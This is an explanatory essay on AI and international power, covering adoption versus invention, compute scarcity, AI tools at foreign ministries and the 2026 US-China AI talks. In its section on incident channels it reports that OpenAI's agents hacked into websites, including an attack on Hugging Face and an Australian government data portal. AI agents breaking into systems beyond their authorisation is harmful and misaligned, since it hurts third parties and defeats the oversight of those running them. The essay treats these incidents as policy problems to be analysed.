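Some scholars think these comparisons of chips and models are a poor guide to power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology changes an economy only when organisations learn to use it, which takes much longer than inventing it. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories and trained their workers to take advantage of electric power.

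The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding argues that this happened because the United States trained many ordinary engineers, who spread new machine tools and production methods from one industry to another.

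Suppose country A's AI raises output by 30 per cent wherever people use it, but only a fifth of A's economy uses it. A's total output rises by 6 per cent. Country B's AI raises output by only 25 per cent, but half of B's economy uses it, so B's total output rises by 12.5 per cent, about twice A's gain even though its AI is worse.

If adoption matters this much, more countries have a chance to compete. Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter at least as much as inventing it. A report cited by DIGITIMES ranks China and several Southeast Asian countries among the world's highest in AI adoption and willingness to use it. But willingness alone may not raise output. Segal also doubts that middle powers can keep up if frontier models continue to need enormous computing power and start to improve themselves.

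The diffusion argument is strongest against Davidson's scenario, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world, because that would require AI to transform a whole economy. It is weaker against a sudden military advantage, because an intelligence agency could use an AI that was much better at hacking without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt AI. Armed forces also need time to test new weapons, train people and change their plans, but a government in a hurry can get one agency to adopt AI much faster than it can a whole economy.

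### When running the models is the hard part

Adoption takes computing power as well as skill, because each agent occupies part of a chip while it works. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has seven times as much computing power as China. If both countries had the same open-weight model, the United States could therefore run roughly seven times as many agents. Access to good models could spread widely while the ability to use them on a large scale stayed concentrated.

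The gap may be even wider for agents. An agent on a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so the speed and size of a chip's memory can matter more than its computing power. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many such agents a chip can serve at once, rates one Nvidia GB300 as equal to eight H200s. Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the GB300, provided about 73 per cent of the world's capacity to run agents in mid-2026 but only half of its peak computing power, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them. However, the index estimates theoretical performance. When Epoch AI ran Kimi K3 on a GB300, the chip achieved about half the predicted performance.

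Computing power is already hard to get. The Institute for Progress reports that TSMC and the main memory suppliers have far more orders than they can fill in 2026, and that some customers are offering twice the normal price. Competition could intensify, because the leading developers' use of computing power has been growing faster than the total supply. Epoch AI expects their share to grow much larger within a few years. If all five developers in the table quadrupled their use every year, as OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's supply grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, they would need the entire supply before the end of 2028. Their growth would have to slow before then, and so would the growth of anyone they could outbid.

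More efficient hardware and models could ease the shortage. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here because the next generation of chips will be a smaller improvement than Blackwell was. Developers also keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power.

How scarce computing power becomes depends largely on how fast people adopt AI. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, supply may keep pace with demand, and followers will have time to buy chips and learn to use them. If adoption is fast, countries without enough chips will have to rent computing power from those that have it. Segal warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off in a dispute over taxes or regulation, and the November rule shows that Washington can restrict what data centres in other countries offer their customers.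 A government whose tax office and hospitals relied on rented agents would have much to lose from such a decision and would need to negotiate to prevent it.

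## What governments have handed to AI, and what AI has given them to negotiate

Foreign ministries rent AI too, though the uses they have disclosed are mostly paperwork and research. Diplomats now also negotiate about AI itself. In 2026 the United States and China began official talks on its dangers while competing to lead in it.

### Chatbots and agents at the State Department

The US State Department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in late 2024. By April 2026 it had about 58,000 users, and staff used it in more than 98 per cent of the department's 270 missions and posts, according to Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, in FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). Employees also use AI to translate and summarise documents, and some embassies have built their own tools.

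The State Department plans to add agents, although its 2025 inventory of AI uses did not explicitly list any. In FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*, the chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, describes putting agents on top of old computer systems to give the department time to repair the worst ones. Ritualo's example is an agent that could coordinate diplomats' moves. Thousands of American diplomats change posts every two or three years, many with children who need schools or dogs to bring along, and the paperwork for each move goes through dozens of systems.

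Ritualo said that the department would let agents stress-test foreign policies but leave the decisions to people. Employees would also be accountable for the results of whatever their agents did, which applies Balakrishnan's principle about accountability to the whole department.

It may be hard to keep testing options separate from deciding between them. Suppose an official has an hour to choose between four responses to a border incident, and an agent reports serious flaws in three of them. The official still makes the decision, but the agent's report has largely determined it. The ban is also only the department's policy as of April 2026, and a later secretary of state could relax it if agents did well at the paperwork.

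### A foreign minister's assistant

Balakrishnan built his assistant from NanoClaw, an open-source program, and a low-cost computer, then published the design so anyone could copy it. It connects to his communication channels, handles voice notes and images, and schedules tasks. Raja Mohan considers its memory crucial. The assistant extracts facts from what it reads and adds them to a knowledge graph, a database that records how facts are connected. If a foreign counterpart complained to Balakrishnan about fishing boats in March, such a system could link the complaint to the person, the meeting and the dispute, and remind him of it before they next met.

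The assistant helps with one of the oldest jobs of a foreign ministry, remembering who said what, but it doesn't take over Balakrishnan's meetings. Much of the database consists of his own speeches and other contributions, so the assistant is partly a way for him to stay consistent with what he has said before.

A record of what a foreign minister has said and heard is also an obvious target for spies. Asha Hemrajani of RSIS told the Bloomberg columnist in Mint that AI systems are vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, which could lead to strategic miscalculation. A spy who altered a few facts might do more harm than one who copied the whole record, because the minister would prepare for his next meeting using a false account of the last one.

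### Tools for peace talks

The Futures Lab at CSIS brought AI closer to negotiation with Strategic Headwinds, a program it built to help shape talks on ending the war in Ukraine. According to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, the lab trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles describing each side's position. The program looks for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire.

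News articles mostly contain the positions that governments want to make public. In the province example, A would accept 50 and B would concede 70. If A publicly insists on 65 and B publicly offers no more than 55, a program that relied on those figures would find no possible deal, although both sides would accept anything from 50 to 70. Strategic Headwinds is therefore likely to be most useful on questions where neither side gains much by bluffing, such as the order in which to exchange prisoners and open crossings.

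The lab also found that general-purpose models could misinterpret the subject. When researchers asked one about deterrence in the Arctic, it associated deterrence with the police and the Arctic with snow, and speculated about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the lab, wants to train models on diplomatic cables to prevent such errors. The example dates from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

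The lab tested eight models on tens of thousands of questions about crises. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17 per cent of scenarios, while some other models favoured escalation in up to 45 per cent. The models also tended to give more aggressive advice to an imaginary American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian or Chinese one. A ministry that asked only on its own country's behalf would not see this difference, but it could check for it by giving the model the same crisis several times with the countries' names swapped.

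The United Nations used AI for a different purpose in Libya in late 2020, during the peace process that followed years of civil war. It used a platform called Remesh to gather and analyse the views of thousands of Libyans. The platform worked on basic mobile phones and supported local dialects, so it could reach people whom an in-person conference would have missed. In Putnam's terms, the mediators were trying to learn what the public would ratify. But a peace deal also needs the consent of armed groups, and citizens' answers are weak evidence of what their commanders will accept.

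None of these systems negotiated or signed anything for a government. But these are only the systems that their makers and users chose to publicise. A ministry that let an agent bargain from behind a human ambassador would have good reason to keep that secret, because the other side, if it knew, would try to trick the agent. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thinks AIs might eventually open a negotiation and leave people to settle the final points.

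### Whether AI helps small delegations catch up

Raja Mohan thinks AI will help smaller states because large powers have often gained an advantage by sending more experts. He predicts that five people could match fifty.

Suppose a conference produces 300 documents a day and each diplomat can read 10. A delegation of five reads 50, while a delegation of fifty has enough capacity to read all 300. If AI makes every diplomat ten times as fast, the small delegation can read everything too, and the large one gains nothing because it already could. AI can therefore close the gap between small and large delegations even if both use it, as long as the amount of work is limited.

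Other parts of the work have no such limit, or AI doesn't speed them up. If the conference holds twenty meetings at once, five people can still speak in only five of them. A good brief also won't give a small country a better alternative to signing. Raja Mohan himself expects the gap between prepared and unprepared foreign ministries to widen, so AI may help Singapore catch up with large powers while poorer small states fall further behind.

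His prediction also depends on the five-person delegation having a "sovereign AI stack", which means models, software and hardware under its own country's control. Few countries have one. Singapore, which plans to use AI agents across its public sector, has signed agreements with the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. It has also formed an AI alliance with South Korea, backed by a $300 million fund. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend that amount about every four hours in 2026.

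A ministry that depends on a foreign supplier could lose the service or have its confidential information exposed. In February Trump ordered every American federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products because of a contract dispute, and a foreign ministry would have even less influence over such a decision. A country preparing for trade talks with Washington might also have its notes and fallback positions on the servers of a company that American courts can order to hand over data.

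A ministry can reduce both risks by running an open-weight model on its own computers. Such models are a few months behind the best ones, which hardly matters for summarising reports or searching old speeches. The gap would matter more if agents negotiated, because stronger models obtained better terms in some of the experiments. For the work that ministries have publicly given to AI, a small state that can afford the computers and the people to run them can therefore become more capable without becoming very dependent.

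### How the US-China talks began

AI has added to the work of senior officials. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The first round took place in New York in September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it as part of wider trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

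On 25 September, while Xi was in Washington, the US and China announced a communication channel for AI incidents and further rounds of talks. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

Beijing called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue. The White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and claimed that the leaders had agreed to adopt Trump's preferred term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Each government could use its own wording at home, much as Israel and the Arab states could each rely on their own reading of Resolution 242. Here the disagreement was harmless because nothing in the deal depended on the name.

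The September announcement left most details for later. Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). Officials later set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves on 19 November, when they met for an hour during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was unclear in early December whether the 27 November round had taken place.

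Putting AI inside the trade talks has advantages. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that progress is easier on farm trade than on AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust. Negotiators can also offer concessions on one subject in return for another. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks just when the two governments need them, so the incident channel should keep working even if the trade talks collapse.

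### What an incident channel needs

A channel for AI incidents needs agreed rules as well as a telephone line. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wants to know who will answer at each end and what counts as an incident. An incident might be a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash. According to Yuyuan Tantian, officials also have to agree on which failures are serious, how soon to report them, what information to share, and what happens to a government that doesn't report.

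The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the time limit would be to write. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, so it could not have met a deadline of two days after the attack. If the two days ran from discovering the cause instead, OpenAI could have reported as late as nine days after the attack ended.

To find the cause of such an attack sooner, American officials would need the power to make a company search its records as soon as Beijing reported a break-in. The White House accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give them that power. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could act before the federal government. An American state can't make a treaty, but California could require developers there to report incidents quickly, and China could adopt a matching rule.

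A government that reports an AI accident may also not be believed. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction, but says it is unclear how the United States or China would convince the other that a similar break-in was not deliberate.

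Suppose the victim of an attack thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it was deliberate. If guilty and innocent governments would both call to say it was an accident, the call doesn't change that estimate. Suppose the caller also hands over the agents' logs. If an innocent government can always produce convincing logs and a guilty one can forge them only one time in five, convincing logs lower the estimate to about 2 per cent. In a crisis, the victim might start at one in two, and the same logs would lower the estimate only to about 17 per cent.

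Logs could also reveal how a company trains its models or what its agents can do. Someone in authority would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether calming the other side was worth revealing that information. AI could help search the logs and remove secrets, but it could not make the other government trust the result unless both governments had agreed beforehand on how to check it.

### A promise about military AI

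Trump and Xi reached a second understanding at the Shenzhen meeting, about AI and war. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that they had agreed people should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

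These versions allow very different things. Suppose an admiral orders a swarm of drones to close a strait for a week, and the drones choose their own targets. The operation satisfies Bessent's second version because a person launched it, but violates his first because no person takes part in each decision to fire. Xi's version could be read either way.

The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so lawyers have no text to interpret. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. He warned that if governments don't define which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Without that definition, an officer who approved every target within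 two seconds would still count as "involved".

An unwritten promise depends heavily on the two people who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He meant to reassure, but his words also limit the assurance to their time in office. To make the promise last, officials would have to write it down, define its terms and find a way to check it. This is ordinary arms-control work, but the two governments have so far given little sign of how they would do it.

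### Negotiating from the lead

The United States is negotiating with China while trying to stay ahead of it. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said before the summit that the two countries would keep competing but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. Afterwards, he argued that keeping the technological lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

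Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead gives him more freedom to approve the talks, presumably because he is less worried about their possible downsides. A simple version of the dominance argument would predict the opposite, that a government becomes less interested in talking as it grows more confident of its lead.

Those who expect AI to bring dominance can reasonably reply that a lead of several months is not a decisive strategic advantage, and that a country expecting to gain one later might still want to prevent accidents until then. Talks about accidents also require the leader to give up very little. A stronger test would be whether the United States accepts a limit on its own progress. It has not agreed to one with China. At the APEC summit, Trump promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI,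 though he also said "we have to be careful".

Others want much more. Amodei has called for developers to slow down together, which could work only if rivals abroad slowed down too. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people staying in control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. Chan thinks a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

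To agree on a slower pace, officials would have to decide what to measure, such as computing power or the share of research that AI does, and then check it in each other's companies. They would also have to persuade developers and legislators at home. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, suggests that the next talks cover a smaller subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Comparing methods commits neither government to anything, but if both later required similar tests, each would have some idea of what the other's developers had checked.
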